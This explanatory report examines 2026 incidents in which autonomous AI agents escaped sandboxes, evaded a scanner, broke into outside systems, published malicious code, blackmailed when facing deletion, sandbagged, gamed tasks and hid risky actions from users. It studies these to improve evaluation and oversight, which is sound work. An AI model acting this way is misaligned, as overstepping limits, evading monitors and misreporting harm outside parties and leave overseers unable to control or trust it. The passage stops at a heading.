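# Unexpected behaviour of autonomous AI agents: new capability or evaluation failure

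## What does it mean for an AI agent to behave unexpectedly?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work through many steps towards a goal with little human direction. Companies use agents to write software, run experiments and look for security flaws. In the summer of 2026, the developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents they were running had done things no one had asked for. In some cases the agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Several of the best-documented events happened in tests or in a developer's internal work, not in public products. The agents may have had an ability that earlier agents lacked, or there may have been an *evaluation failure*, meaning that a reasonable test, or a correctly built one, would have revealed or prevented the behaviour.

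OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a small example from an internal evaluation of a model that could work alone for very long periods. Its task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found a real improvement. It had been told to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions, which ask entrants to submit results to a public repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed-off computer in which it ran, and then posted its result on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it.

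OpenAI reports that earlier models gave up on the public posting without finding any weakness, which suggests a new ability. But it also concedes that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured failures of this kind. An evaluation with two conflicting instructions, a blocked network and several hours to work might have done so. The comparison with earlier models is also unclear, because a model that stopped early might have succeeded if it had kept going. OpenAI does not report how often each model tried or how often its attempts succeeded, and both figures are needed to separate ability from inclination.

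### Agents, harnesses and tests

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and repeats. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, permissions and automatic checks. It turns the model's text into actions, feeds the outcomes back, and may stop the loop to ask a person for approval.

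The same model can behave very differently in another harness. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI then built an evaluation to measure how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during such tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the harness and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT product. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a smaller effect from the format of the test, which shifts measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. That could still be enough to change whether a model passes.

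A *pre-deployment evaluation* is a test run on a model before a given group may use it, whether that group is the public or only the developer's own staff. Some evaluations measure what a model can do and others what it tends to do. For dangerous abilities, testers want to know the most a model can do, and CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes such evaluations as giving upper bounds on potential risk. The bound's reliability depends on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. If they put in too little effort, the model scores below its true ability and the bound is too low.

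This is why testers sometimes switch safeguards off. If a model refuses a task, or a filter blocks its requests, testers learn little about whether it could do the task, and an attacker may find a way round the filter. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) therefore argues for testing models without safeguards, to estimate the harm an adversary could do with unrestricted access, and with them, to see what protection they add. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber test in which models had open internet access and the developers' cyber classifiers, which filter against misuse, were disabled. Testers wanted to measure the models' maximum capability under conditions like those a capable human attacker would have.

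"Safeguards off" can mean more than one thing. In the tests that Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes, the models lacked the classifiers and monitoring that come with the public versions but had kept their safety training. Anthropic sometimes tests versions without that training too. Anthropic says that running models without the public safeguards is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained, which was not the case in these incidents.

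### Capability, propensity and opportunity

An agent does something only when it has the capability, propensity and opportunity to do it. *Capability* is what the agent can do if it tries. *Propensity* is how often it tries when it has the chance. *Opportunity* is whether its surroundings make the action possible and give the agent a reason to take it.

A locksmith can open her neighbour's front door in two minutes, which is a capability. In thirty years she has never opened a door uninvited, which tells us about her propensity. Then a water pipe bursts behind the locked door while the neighbour is away, which gives her an opportunity. If she lets herself in, we would not conclude that her capability is new.

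In the NanoGPT case, the capability was finding a weakness in the sandbox. The propensity was to keep going at a barrier where earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user. The opportunity came from the sandbox's flaw and the contest page's request for a public submission.

The philosophical account of capability in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) is close to the everyday one: a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Propensity is harder to pin down, because more of it is not always better or worse. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into a formula. The standard model gives the chance of success on a task as

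$$\sigma(a(\theta - b)),$$

where $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ is the task's difficulty, $a$ sets how sharply the odds change around that difficulty, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves,

$$A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)),$$

with $A$ a scaling factor. Now $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average, at $15. A reckless chooser misses it and so does a timid one.

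Persistence seems to follow the same pattern. An agent with too little hands back unfinished work, and one with too much keeps trying after it meets a boundary. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that estimates of capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone. Their evidence comes largely from multiple-choice questions put to models they had steered by prompting, which is very different from an agent working for hours on a network. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, a follow-up by Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), supplies test questions for 28 propensities, including risk aversion and need for power, but not persistence.

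Opportunity gets less attention in the measurement literature, but regulators and evaluators use the idea. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to consider propensities and "affordances" as well as capabilities. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, sorts its findings about agents inside AI companies under "means", "motive" and "opportunity", in a summary reposted by Backlist. Separating the three is useful because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, showing that a system can complete a task is weak evidence of when it will attempt the task or whether its deployment permits the harm.

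### Where the surprise happens

A surprising result may mean that a test worked, since tests exist to find things out. If an agent solves a problem that its testers thought was beyond it, they have learned something with little harm done. But when the agent's actions reach people outside the test, containment has also failed. A test run with safeguards off is also poor evidence of how an agent behaves with ordinary customers. In a notice about incidents at two outside testers, OpenAI (2026) stresses that such tests measure underlying capability and do not show how models ordinarily behave in public deployments.

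*Internal deployment* is the use of a model by its developer's staff for real work, before or without public release. Unexpected behaviour at this stage is stronger evidence against the earlier tests, because someone has already judged the model fit for staff to use. It may also do more damage per user, because staff agents can have access to company code and computers. But the developer can watch a small group closely and withdraw the model quickly, as OpenAI did with its long-running model.

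Outsiders see little of this setting. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that developers will use their most advanced systems internally first. METR examined agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR considers periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising for risks from misaligned models than the current practice of assessing one model at its public release.

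Definitions of internal deployment differ. Many cover only systems that outsiders cannot use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) includes any model that performs privileged tasks inside the company, because a model on public sale may also be doing sensitive work there. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that the line between research and deployment is also blurred, which could let working systems escape the rules. The NanoGPT case is hard to place because it happened in an evaluation, but OpenAI presents it among the lessons of internal use.

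In *public deployment*, far more people use the model, and for more tasks, normally with all its safeguards on. If it behaves unexpectedly at this stage, the tests and any period of internal use missed the behaviour, and the safeguards did not stop it. But heavy use also exposes rare behaviour, so one event is little evidence of how common the behaviour is. Anthropic states that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its agents did in testing. If so, accurate records of the same model could be alarming in the laboratory and uneventful among customers.

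### Unexpected by whom?

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. It says it did not anticipate that an agent would use that access against real people, or the extent and severity of what followed. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

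The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising", given open internet access and disabled filters, but was surprised that AISI had used no network sandbox. One can expect some trouble and still misjudge how much. AISI says that it had judged the risk of open access acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The judgement had once been reasonable but was out of date. Willison commented after the disclosure, so the remark shows that the outcome made sense to an expert in hindsight, which is weaker evidence than a prediction made beforehand.

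Experts can also be surprised by what AI agents do. After a separate incident, the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called it "quite mind-blowing" that it had all happened autonomously, in a post quoted by TechCentral.ie. Members of the public mostly know these systems as chat products with filters, so they have even less reason to expect what a model does in a test without filters. Calling behaviour "unexpected" therefore means little without saying who held the expectation and when.

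### Both readings at once

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the year's autonomous cyberattacks in one sentence as both alarming breakthroughs and company-wide failures. Both descriptions can be true, because whether a model has a new ability is a separate question from whether the people and equipment around it provided an adequate test.

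The case for new abilities with adequate tests comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

| | Test adequate | Test inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| **Ability new** | Testing before public release: developers could not rule out help with biological weapons, so they added safeguards. | Internal testing: OpenAI's agents combined previously unknown software flaws and broke into Hugging Face. |
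| **Ability old** | Replay of internal sessions: OpenAI's model tried to reach colleagues' machines without good reason, and OpenAI judged the lapse minor before restoring access. | Outside partner's test: Anthropic's models used basic techniques on real companies because the test was wrongly connected to the internet. |

The biological-weapons example may belong a row lower, because failing to rule out an ability doesn't show that the model has it. The Anthropic example's placement is more certain, because the models exploited things like weak passwords and Anthropic itself judges the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment. The NanoGPT case probably belongs with the Hugging Face case, if finding the weakness took an ability earlier models lacked and not just a longer search.

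Whether a case reflects a new ability or an evaluation failure affects how people should respond. A new ability calls for a new risk assessment that covers what else the model can now do, who should have access to it, and whether rival models will soon match it. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and repairing one company's sandbox won't affect those models. An evaluation failure calls for better tests and tighter containment. AISI is adding finer network controls and live monitoring, and will check that its test tasks can be solved in the intended way.

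A developer that mistakes a new ability for a faulty set-up will fix the set-up and may then run a stronger model in it on the old assumptions, while one that mistakes a set-up error for a leap in ability may revise its risk assessment and leave the error in place. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related criticism in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, where he compares fixing each problem as it appears to sitting on a time bomb. OpenAI says no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so it combines testing with limited, monitored use and keeps the ability to pause.

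## How can a new ability be told apart from a missed test?

With the two figures missing from the NanoGPT case, how often each model tried and how often it succeeded, and an estimate of how often it had the chance at all, an investigator could work out where a change in behaviour came from. The chance of an event in a single run is the product of three factors:

$$P(\text{event}) = P(\text{opportunity}) \times P(\text{attempt} \mid \text{opportunity}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}).$$

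The vertical bar reads "given". The second factor is propensity and the third is capability.

In a hypothetical case, a company replaces its old model with a new one. With either model, one run in a hundred happens to expose a password that the agent is not authorised to use. The old model tries the password in 2% of those runs, and 10% of its attempts succeed. The new model tries it in 20% of those runs, and 50% of its attempts succeed.

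| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity, per run | 0.01 | 0.01 | none |
| Attempt, given opportunity | 0.02 | 0.2 | 10-fold |
| Success, given attempt | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5-fold |
| Event, per run | 0.00002 | 0.001 | 50-fold |

Events rise from one in 50,000 runs to one in 1,000. The new model is more skilful, but its greater readiness to try accounts for more of the rise. Someone who saw only the events might conclude instead that the model had learned to break into things.

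If no test run exposes a password, the first factor is zero, so both models score zero however many runs there are. A test that copied ordinary use, with a password exposed in one run in a hundred, would need many runs, because 200 runs of the new model would show no success about 82% of the time. If testers exposed a password in all 200 runs, they would expect about 40 attempts and 20 successes from the new model, and four attempts and probably no success from the old one. They would therefore need to count attempts as well as successes to notice that the old model had tried.

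The factors are not fully independent. A stronger agent may spot openings that a weaker one misses, so it may have more opportunities as well as a higher success rate. Longer runs also add opportunities. If an agent has a 1% chance of overstepping at each obstacle, it has about a 5% chance of overstepping at least once in a run with five obstacles, and about a 40% chance in a run with fifty. A model that works for days could overstep many more times than its predecessor without being more able or more inclined to overstep at a given obstacle.

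### Changing one thing at a time

To separate the three factors, an investigator tries to hold two constant and change the third. Seven checks are useful, and each has two possible outcomes.

| Check | If the behaviour or ability is there | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Put the older model in the same environment | It is not new, and earlier tests missed it | The newer model is more able or more inclined; attempt counts show which |
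| Repair the environment and rerun | The fault was not the whole cause | The fault supplied the opportunity; ability and inclination may remain |
| Change only the harness | It probably belongs to the model more than to the set-up | The harness was supplying the opportunity or encouraging the attempt |
| Look through earlier test results | Testers had the evidence and overlooked it | A new ability is more likely, if those tests could have shown it |
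| Elicit the older model harder | The ability is old and the first elicitation was weak | A new ability is more likely |
| Search training records for precursors | Training may have rewarded it | The cause lies elsewhere, or the search was too narrow |
| Retrain without the suspect data | Those data were not the main cause | Those data contributed |

Anthropic applied most of these checks, or similar ones, in a September 2026 assessment of its wrongly connected cybersecurity tests. By then it had found four incidents in those tests in which agents got into outsiders' systems.

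To compare models, Anthropic copied the record of each incident up to the moment before a harmful step and had other models continue from there. At the point where Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious software package, Mythos 5 itself held back in about 23% of replays. Four of the other eight models held back in about 80% or more. Most of the remaining four, which were mainly older models, held back in 53 to 67%, so a test that brought some of these older models to the same point could have revealed the tendency earlier. The order was different in another incident, where the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 held back about 85% of the time and the newer Opus 5 almost never did, so one decision point is not enough to rank models.

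A replay of this kind measures the older model's propensity but is weak evidence about its capability, because it gives the model an opportunity that it might never have reached by itself. The investigator has to run the model from the beginning to learn whether it could have reached that opportunity.

Repairing the test environment reveals little about the model. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the tests had been isolated as intended, which is very plausible, but isolation would prevent such incidents with any model, reckless or careful. Recreating the fault in a harmless setting is more informative. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, so every run gave the model an opportunity to exceed it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, against roughly 30% for the newer Opus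 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the lower figure to the real world.

If the harness or the instructions change and the model stays the same, a change in behaviour can't come from a new ability. The Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation, and in several of them the evidence comes from this kind of check. Kimi K2 Thinking was asked to improve a prompt for solving maths problems, and often wrote the answers to the practice set into the prompt. It stopped when the harness made it note after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. In a test where Claude Opus 4.1 faced deletion, it blackmailed people in 86% of runs. The rate fell to 18% when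 experimenters removed one instruction, which told the model to consider what the situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals.

Anthropic's replays show that propensity can also shift within a single run. Mythos 5 never stopped at the points tested when it had no reminder of which systems were in scope. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when the same reminder came three turns earlier. An evaluation that states the rules just before the decision will therefore make an agent look much more obedient than it would be hours into a job.

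Editing the evidence in a replay can show what the behaviour depends on. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It acted against the company's system in about 69% of replays, and in almost as many (67%) when given evidence that the business was real. A notice that access was not permitted cut the figure to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions were harmless reading. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real but had failed to ask whether it had permission.

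Old records can show when a behaviour first appeared, if the search is thorough enough. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The fourth incident is evidence that breaking into outsiders' systems did not begin with the newest models. Anthropic had also described milder forms of the same faults in earlier system cards, the reports a developer publishes on a model's tests. But it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope, so by its own account this was a missed test.

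The causes in training are less clear. In records of its training runs, Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in a way that favours continuing. These examples did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training was not directly rewarding them, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. Adding more training aimed at good conduct reduced the bias, but this doesn't show what caused it. Removing suspect data and retraining would be a better test of cause, since the original and retrained models would differ only in those data, though it requires another training run.

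### When an old ability looks new

If testers give the old model a short prompt and twenty turns, and a year later give its successor a better harness and two hundred turns, some of the difference in score will come from the changes in the test setup. Reid and colleagues note that developers design memory and planning tools to get stronger performance from a model, and that harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex serve the same purpose, but the paper doesn't measure the effect.

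*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) measures how much an existing agent can be improved with a small amount of computing. The experimenters took an agent that solved hacking puzzles from the InterCode CTF collection and limited themselves to the equivalent of eight hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. Their methods included allowing more attempts and turns, rewriting the agent's instructions and training the model on its own successes. Within that limit they raised its score by more than 40% without outside help. This is a relative gain, so an agent that had solved 50 puzzles in 100 would now solve more than 70. The gain may not carry over to real targets, which might not allow repeated attempts, but it is large enough to be mistaken for the effect of a new generation of model.

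A model may also score below its ability because it is holding back, which researchers call sandbagging. A model can do this without planning to deceive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports a maths test in which the documentation described what would happen to the model's deployment if it scored too well. DeepSeek R1 often took this as an instruction to underperform. If testers later removed the documentation, the score would rise and the ability would look new.

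The same post shows how to tell whether a model is unable or unwilling to do a task. Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a software library, but the library's existing errors made the check fail and blocked the change. In 13% of runs, the model found a workaround and left errors unfixed. The researchers reasoned that if it was avoiding work, it would use workarounds less often when there were fewer errors, and it did. If it had misunderstood the task, they expected it to say sometimes that the errors were best left alone when asked about the situation from outside, but it never did. In some other runs it fixed every error, so a tester who counted only finished repairs would have underestimated its ability. The researchers found no attempt to hide what it had done, though they warn that the model may have recognised the test.

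The scoring rule can also make an ability appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues gathered tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did well, and called these abilities emergent. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how performance was measured. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One of them, exact match, gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. When they used measures that gave partial credit, the improvement looked smooth.

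If a task has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability $p^{20}$. With a success rate of 80% per step, it completes the task about 1% of the time. This rises to 12% with a per-step rate of 90%, and to 36% with a rate of 95%. Steady improvement at each step therefore takes the completion rate from almost nothing to about a third. Modest gains from elicitation can also have large effects on long tasks, since going from 80% to 90% per step makes completion about ten times as likely.

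A break-in does damage only when enough of its steps succeed, so the all-or-nothing measure is the right one for the network's owner, and the jump in danger is real even if partial credit would smooth it out. Du, Zeng and colleagues later found, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), that some jumps remain even under measures that give partial credit. They compared models by their loss, which is their average error in predicting text, and on some tasks scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues found that training a model on the task in question moved the jump to weaker models, which made it possible to predict some jumps.

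An investigator can score older models on each step of the task. If their partial scores had been rising for a year, the ability was developing gradually and the tests were too coarse to show it. If the partial scores stayed flat even after strong efforts to draw out the ability, a new ability becomes the better explanation.

### What investigators have asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least closely reviewing the work.

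Such an investigation would first establish which models took part, under what conditions and safeguards, and how their reasoning developed. It would ask whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. Then it would look for causes. METR wants to know whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause.

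The access METR asks for would allow nearly all of the seven checks. Researchers would run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would get complete transcripts or environments, interview staff, and use automatic classifiers to count similar incidents in the training data. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests ablations, which remove part of the training data to see what changes. It accepts that this could take weeks or months, and proposes narrower early investigations to get basic facts out sooner.

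An investigation also depends on what records the developer has kept. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on accident investigation in fields such as aviation and sorts the causes of incidents into three kinds. System factors are fixed before the run, such as training data, learning methods, standing instructions and the surrounding software. Contextual factors belong to the particular task, tools and information. Cognitive errors are visible failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action. An agent that overlooks a warning makes an error of observation, while one that registers the warning and carries on makes an error of decision. The difference between these two errors is close to the difference between ability and inclination, although the three categories do not correspond exactly to capability, propensity and opportunity.

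Researchers found that a malicious email could lead Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to reveal private information. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from what Microsoft and the researchers published whether the assistant had failed to recognise the email's instructions as malicious or had recognised them and complied. To find out, they would need the activity logs and the model's reasoning.

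They recommend that every incident report include:

- the exact version of the model and system, with settings such as the random seed where these are not sensitive
- the parts of the activity log that bear on the incident, with private details removed
- the tools the agent had, what each allowed it to do, and what access each required.

Developers should keep much more than this, including complete logs from the model and the software around it, training documentation, a record of changes between versions, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. They should give this material to investigators on request. Storage and privacy limit how long companies can keep it. When the paper appeared, Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, and some business customers of OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements under which the companies kept nothing by default.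 An incident discovered six weeks after it happened might therefore be impossible to reconstruct.

### Why the answer may stay uncertain

Agents do not behave the same way each time, so a single run can mislead in either direction. One of Anthropic's agents, an internal research model, stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real. When Anthropic replayed that moment many times, the model backed off in only about 5.5% of replays, so the original run alone would have given too favourable a view of its judgement. Comparing models on a small number of runs can also mislead. If an older model does nothing wrong in 20 runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

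Investigators cannot always recreate the original conditions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists the full message history and copies of the files as they were at the time as the minimum for replication. These may not be enough if the agent used live services that have since changed. In its longer replays, Anthropic used a language model to imitate the services' replies, but warns that this may produce unrepresentative behaviour. Anthropic also used language models to grade most of the results and could not check every grade by hand, so it trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

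A model's stated reasoning may not show why it acted. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because its models had kept writing that their targets were simulated. By September, it thought it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote. When separate copies of Mythos 5 looked at the evidence from its run piece by piece, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas during the run the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time. In replays, adding stronger evidence that the target was real just before the model committed to its plan raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went ahead stayed near 45%, so the stated belief probably did not drive the behaviour. The incidents still involved old abilities, but Anthropic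 no longer treats the faulty set-up as most of the explanation.

Outsiders can rarely run such experiments. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but cut nothing from it. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face attack, but did not cover earlier incidents in training. Anthropic has since widened METR's access, giving it an initial eight weeks to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to staff who may share confidential information.

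Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers need the same access as employees throughout development. It notes that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier. For now, such access depends largely on the developer's consent. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials judged that the attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

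## Why did tests miss what agents did in ordinary use?

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a model its staff were already using had misbehaved in ways its existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI had built the model to work alone for very long periods, and had announced two months earlier that it had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The deployment was internal, with monitored access for a limited group of staff.

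OpenAI describes two failures in detail. In the NanoGPT case, an internal evaluation, the model kept trying for about an hour to get out of its sandbox, where earlier models had given up. In the other, the model noticed while working on a problem that other systems had submitted private solutions. It tried to get those solutions from the computers that ran the evaluation, and when an automatic scanner blocked the attempt, it worked around the scanner and told the user it was doing so. Many safety controls judge one action at a time, and each step in a sequence like this can look acceptable by itself.

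OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new evaluations and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. It also gave staff a clearer view of long sessions and built a monitor that follows an agent's *trajectory*, the full sequence of its reasoning and actions on one task. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user. To check these changes, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. One of the missed actions was a command that timed out but would otherwise have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. OpenAI then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks of use.

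OpenAI gives no count of sessions or incidents, and no figure for "considerably more". The account is good evidence that the tests missed something, but nobody outside the company can tell from it whether the model misbehaved in one session in ten or one in ten thousand, or how much the changes reduced the misbehaviour.

### Is persistence an ability or an inclination?

Persistence is probably both a propensity and an ability. The model kept trying at a point where earlier models stopped, which suggests a propensity. But an hour of useful trying also takes ability, because the agent has to remember what it has attempted, recognise a dead end and think of something else. An agent without those skills could keep repeating the same failed step.

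OpenAI's description does not make clear whether the earlier models looked for vulnerabilities. It says that they would "simply stop and return to the user" when they hit a barrier, but also that in the NanoGPT task they "did not manage to find vulnerabilities", which suggests that they may have looked. The inclination to look is new if they stopped, but if they looked and failed, only the success is new. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the account as saying that they looked, and argues that a model searching for a way out of its sandbox is a serious warning whether or not it finds one.

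Some of the apparent inclination may have been poor memory. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as runs went on, and that a model trained to remember them stayed within bounds for longer. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder about scope lost more than half its effect within three turns, which fits this explanation. Mowshowitz doubts that forgetting was the main problem, and the scanner case supports him, because the model described the restriction while it was working around it.

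The harness can also make an agent persist. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) describes a small pilot that ran Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that harmless errors had made impossible or difficult. Half of the 80 runs used a "goal" mode, in which the harness keeps the agent working until it meets a stated goal. There were 39 risky behaviours in the ordinary runs and 52 in the goal-mode runs. In one goal-mode run, the agent stopped when it found a website was blocked, then got round the block after the harness told it to continue.

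A developer may also train persistence into a model unintentionally. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that the standard tests reward agents for carrying on. In WebArena, which tests agents on websites, an agent that uses turns to check its work risks reaching the step limit and getting no credit. Graders of web agents have given a score of zero both to an agent that stops and asks and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. If developers select a model on such scores, it would learn to carry on. However, the paper bases this argument on scoring rules and does not trace any particular incident to them.

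### Tests without obstacles

A ten-minute test can't show what an agent does in its second hour. OpenAI concludes that evaluations should match real use in both run length and tasks. It also says that when its model improved on the tests built from incidents, the model behaved more safely in actual use. Many benchmarks also assume that the agent can complete every task, but in ordinary work files go missing, websites refuse requests and permissions are wrong.

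In May 2026, Jha and colleagues reported how agents behave when such things go wrong. They gave agents simple office requests, such as summarising a file, in software environments where the researchers could trigger errors at will and the agents could still reach most of the internet. The set-up included no attacker or malicious text. They tested five agent systems (Codex, Claude Code, Claw Code, Magentic-One and the HAL Generalist Agent) with nine models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. A language model graded each run against a list of 13 unsafe behaviours that the researchers had drawn up from earlier runs. They call unsafe behaviour that follows a harmless error an "accidental meltdown".

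Of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (65%) contained at least one behaviour of medium or high severity, and those runs contained two such behaviours on average. The rates varied greatly by type of error. The table excludes the 80 pilot runs.

| Request | Error | Runs with a medium- or high-severity behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse a file online | Website refuses, citing too many requests | 92% |
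| Read a value from a protected file | File needs administrator rights | 89% |
| Summarise a local file | File does not exist | 81% |
| Summarise a local file | Agent lacks permission to read it | 80% |
| Analyse data at a web address | Page does not exist | 70% |
| Find details on a web page | Part of the page is missing | 14% |
| Run a short program | A software component is missing | 11% |

When the researchers gave agents the same kinds of task without the error, the behaviour almost vanished. In 406 successful runs of these error-free tasks, the grader found one medium-severity behaviour and none of high severity. These agents would therefore have looked very safe in a test with only error-free tasks.

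The behaviours included searching through unrelated files, taking administrator rights, switching off security checks on a web connection and using a simulated email tool to ask strangers for the missing data. In one run, an agent without permission to read a file searched elsewhere, found the protected value and exposed an unrelated secret key in the process. In another, an agent mistook a search engine's page for the data it wanted and reported findings from it. Agents disclosed only about half of the medium- and high-severity behaviours in their final reports to the user.

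In one trial run, an agent using GPT-5.2 could not find a text file on a researcher's website, so it found the researcher's public code and read every text file there. One of them was a well-known safety benchmark containing requests for help with a bioweapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and the university's administration and campus security eventually became involved.

Every run behind the 65% figure contained an error, and some environments left administrator rights easy to obtain, so the figure doesn't estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. "Medium" severity also covers risky plans and failed attempts. With GPT-5, between 58% and 85% of attempts succeeded, depending on the harness. The grading seems fairly sound. Human experts agreed with the grader on the type of behaviour 96.5% of the time, though a second model's judgement of whether a run contained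 a meltdown matched the grader's only 82% of the time.

Most of this behaviour could have been found without very long runs. Jha and colleagues calculated that stopping every agent after three steps would have prevented 70% of the meltdowns, so a test that short would have missed those. Stopping after 20 steps would have prevented only 5%. Harnesses count steps differently, but most of these agents had clearly gone wrong early. The tests missed the meltdowns more because they didn't include an error than because they were too short.

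A test like this could have found much of the same behaviour two years earlier. Every combination of model and harness produced meltdowns, including those with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Five of the 13 behaviours did become steadily more common from GPT-4o through GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and these five seem to depend most on skill and inventiveness.

### One run and one score

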